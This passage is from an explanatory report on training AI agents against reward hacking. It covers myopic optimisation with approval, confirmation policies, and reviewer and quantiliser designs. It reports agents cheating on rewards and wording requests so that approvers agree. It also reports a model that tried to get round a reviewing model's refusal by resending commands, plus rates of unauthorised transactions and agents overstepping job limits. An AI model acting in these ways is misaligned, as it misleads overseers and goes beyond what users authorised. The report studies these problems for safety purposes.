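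The group does not appear to have revised its advice. Shah wrote in the discussion of the post by Farquhar and colleagues that the core team had moved on to other things, though he hoped others would continue the work. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists MONA among the remedies for deceptive agents. Heath argues that the main task now is to build learned overseers with enough foresight to teach an agent something useful.

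However, the original reasons for waiting have weakened. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It is hard to call such an agent weak or its work low-stakes. The remaining argument for waiting is that people can still find and fix most cheating.

A developer could have trouble telling when that is no longer true. Suppose a programming agent learns to leave out error checks because its code then runs faster. The programs crash months later, and everyone blames bad luck. The developer might discover the cause by training a second agent with MONA and noticing that its code crashes less often, but few companies would pay for that experiment unless they already suspected a problem. The scores used in training would also make the second agent look worse.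 Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a high-quality test kept out of training might show which agent is better.

Waiting for a crisis is also risky, because writing approvals that teach an agent something useful takes practice, and a developer would probably do it badly the first time.

### Whether competitors would accept the restriction

In the group's post, Farquhar writes that a coalition might support AI designs that are good enough instead of as powerful as possible, if people felt confident that they could "still have the nice things they want". He calls this a hope and a gamble. Lindner told Filan that MONA might take agents far enough beyond human ability to provide many of the benefits of superhuman AI, or to automate safety research, without many of the risks.

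A rival can drop the restriction, and it may have good commercial reasons to. Suppose a harmful plan costs 10 in total, but the parcel firm bears only 3 of that and the rest falls on drivers, customers and small carriers. Free search is then worth 12 − 15p to the firm, where p is the chance of harm, and it matches the endorsed plan at 33% instead of 23%. If the chance of harm is 30%, free search is worth 7.5 to the firm, slightly more than the endorsed plan, but only 5.4 to everyone together. The firm would choose free search even if it estimated every number correctly, and would do so more readily if a competitor was already using it to win customers.

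A coalition would therefore need some way to make developers bear more of the harm, or to check that they had followed the restriction. Checking would be hard because nobody can easily tell from a finished agent how far ahead its training counted rewards. Members would therefore have to disclose training methods that they keep secret for commercial and security reasons.

One participant in the MONA discussion asked why companies had not already adopted the method if it could produce capable agents. Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, did not want to speculate publicly about companies' reasons. But he doubted that any leading developer was competent enough to have found every improvement already. He also noted that MONA tends to lower the measured reward, and that there was little serious reward hacking to prevent at the time. In his later interview with Wiblin, he said that carrying out safety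 work within a company's competing constraints was harder than deciding what work to do.

A leading developer will sacrifice time and money for safety, at least after something has gone wrong. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks in 2026, and held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, to strengthen its security after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also monitors Astra whenever outside customers have it use tools, at "significant compute cost". But neither measure required OpenAI to give up strategies its models might learn, as Farquhar's coalition would have to do permanently.

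### What leading developers do in training

No leading developer appears to have announced that it trains agents only on prior approval. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), agents that reason and use tools usually get a single score when they finish, based mainly on whether the answer is right and sometimes also on its length, the agent's use of tools or the quality of its reasoning.

The companies' own documents describe a mixture of signals:

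- OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason, penalises cheating and unauthorised actions that arise in training, and has the models work through examples of how its rules apply.
- Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which predates Gemini 4, lists data for reinforcement learning alongside examples of following instructions and records of human preferences.
- xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) mentions supervised training on examples, followed by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals".
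- Anthropic monitors its models' behaviour during training and reviews its training data for reward hacking.

A phrase like "synthetic reward signals" could mean anything from an automatic test to another model's rating, so these descriptions don't show how much of the reward depends on results. People also do less of the judging than they used to. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was OpenAI's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

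Some developers judge an agent's steps but still base the reward on the final result. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a model for scientific work, describes giving each session one final reward for solving the task and using a separate weight to determine which of the agent's intermediate actions should get credit. This could stop a pointless or suspicious step from getting credit when the session succeeds. But a step that looks acceptable and sets up a cheat can still get credit from the final reward.

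### Approval at the time of use

Developers ask for human approval mostly after training, when the agent is about to act. This safeguard is separate from approval during training, and either can exist without the other. When the parcel manager rates proposals during training, her ratings change what the agent tends to propose, but the firm might later let it act without asking. Refusing a proposal at the time of use stops that one action but doesn't change what training has taught the agent to propose. If the firm trained the agent on final figures, it may also have learned to word its requests so that she agrees.

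OpenAI gives Astra a confirmation policy for when to pause for the user's approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages, and trains it to follow the policy. OpenAI measured the effect in simulated workplaces that it deliberately filled with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

| Test result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
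| Any misaligned outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy more than halved the older model's overall rate, so asking first can make up for a lot of bad judgement. It made much less difference to Astra, which had already learned to be more careful. A confirmation rule also depends on the agent recognising when it applies. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, Google trained its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model to recognise high-stakes actions.

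The approver may also be another model. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a protected area and can block them. OpenAI tested what its agents did after a refusal. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of cases, usually by sending a similar command again, and Astra never did.

Most of these checks cover one action at a time, but agents increasingly work through long series of tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI launched *dots*, agents that run continuously, handle a user's messages and recurring work, and often delegate to other agents. The company tested whether they stayed within the limits of each job when given several in a row. With five tasks between the first and the last, they overstepped moderately in 8.6% of samples, for example by carrying information from one job into an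 unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, the rate was 19.7%. None of the breaches was severe, but a user who approved every purchase and email might still not notice that the agent had gone beyond what they asked for.

### Mixed designs

Developers could train on outcomes where people can check the results and undo the failures, and rely on approval everywhere else. The parcel firm might let its agent experiment with the next day's routes, since the firm would know by that evening whether the parcels had arrived, but use approval to train it on contracts and accounts. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a data centre and may do anything within a safe range of settings. They consider such limits sensible where designers know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to reach any given result, but an agent that can use a computer has many ways to reach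 a result.

The division can also fail when effects or habits carry over from one side to the other. A new route may get every parcel delivered by evening but wear out the drivers over six months. Anthropic's experiment with faulty training tasks suggests that an agent that learned to cheat on routes might also cheat on contracts.

Another mixed design lets an agent search freely in a simulation and has a person review its plans before anyone acts on them. This protects the real world during the search, but the agent may find a plan that works only because of a flaw in the simulator. The reviewer then has to tell good surprising plans from bad ones when both have excellent simulated results. Suppose 30% of the plans that reach her are harmful, and the firm falls back on the endorsed plan, worth 7, whenever she rejects one.

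| Reviewer | Harmful plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 0% | 5.4 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 6.2 |
| Judges well | 80% | 20% | 8.8 |
| Has been misled | 20% | 50% | 4.7 |

A firm with a reviewer does better than one that never searched only if the reviewer judges well. If the reviewer is misled, the firm does worse than it would with no reviewer, and Wen and colleagues' experiments show how training can mislead reviewers. The design is therefore most promising where a reliable test can do the reviewing, as proof checkers do in mathematics.

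A participant in the MONA discussion suggested having a strong, not fully trusted model propose ideas and a weaker, trusted model decide what to do. Training would reward the strong model only when the weaker one approved its ideas. Shah saw a serious problem if developers also trained the weaker model to succeed at the task, because it would learn to accept whatever the strong model advised and would no longer restrain it. If they didn't train the weaker model this way, he thought they would probably lose much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. They could also use only the weaker model as an agent, whereas MONA can in principle train their most capable one.

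Developers could also limit how hard an agent optimises. Filan described *quantilisers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed. They aim for a very good score instead of the best one, on the theory that the very best scores probably come from cheating. The parcel agent, for example, might choose at random among the top tenth of plans. If one plan in a hundred is a trick and the tricks all score highest, the chance of choosing one is 10%, however many plans the agent considers. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the other plans in the top tenth. The agent's choice is worth 9.8 on average if they are good surprises worth 12, but only 5.3 if they are ordinary plans worth 7, in which case the firm would have been better off with the plan its manager endorsed.

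Filan guessed that quantilisers would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up, partly because nobody knows which scores are high enough to be suspicious. Lindner thought neither method was clearly better in theory, since designers can adjust both towards safety or performance, and said he would like someone to compare them in practice.
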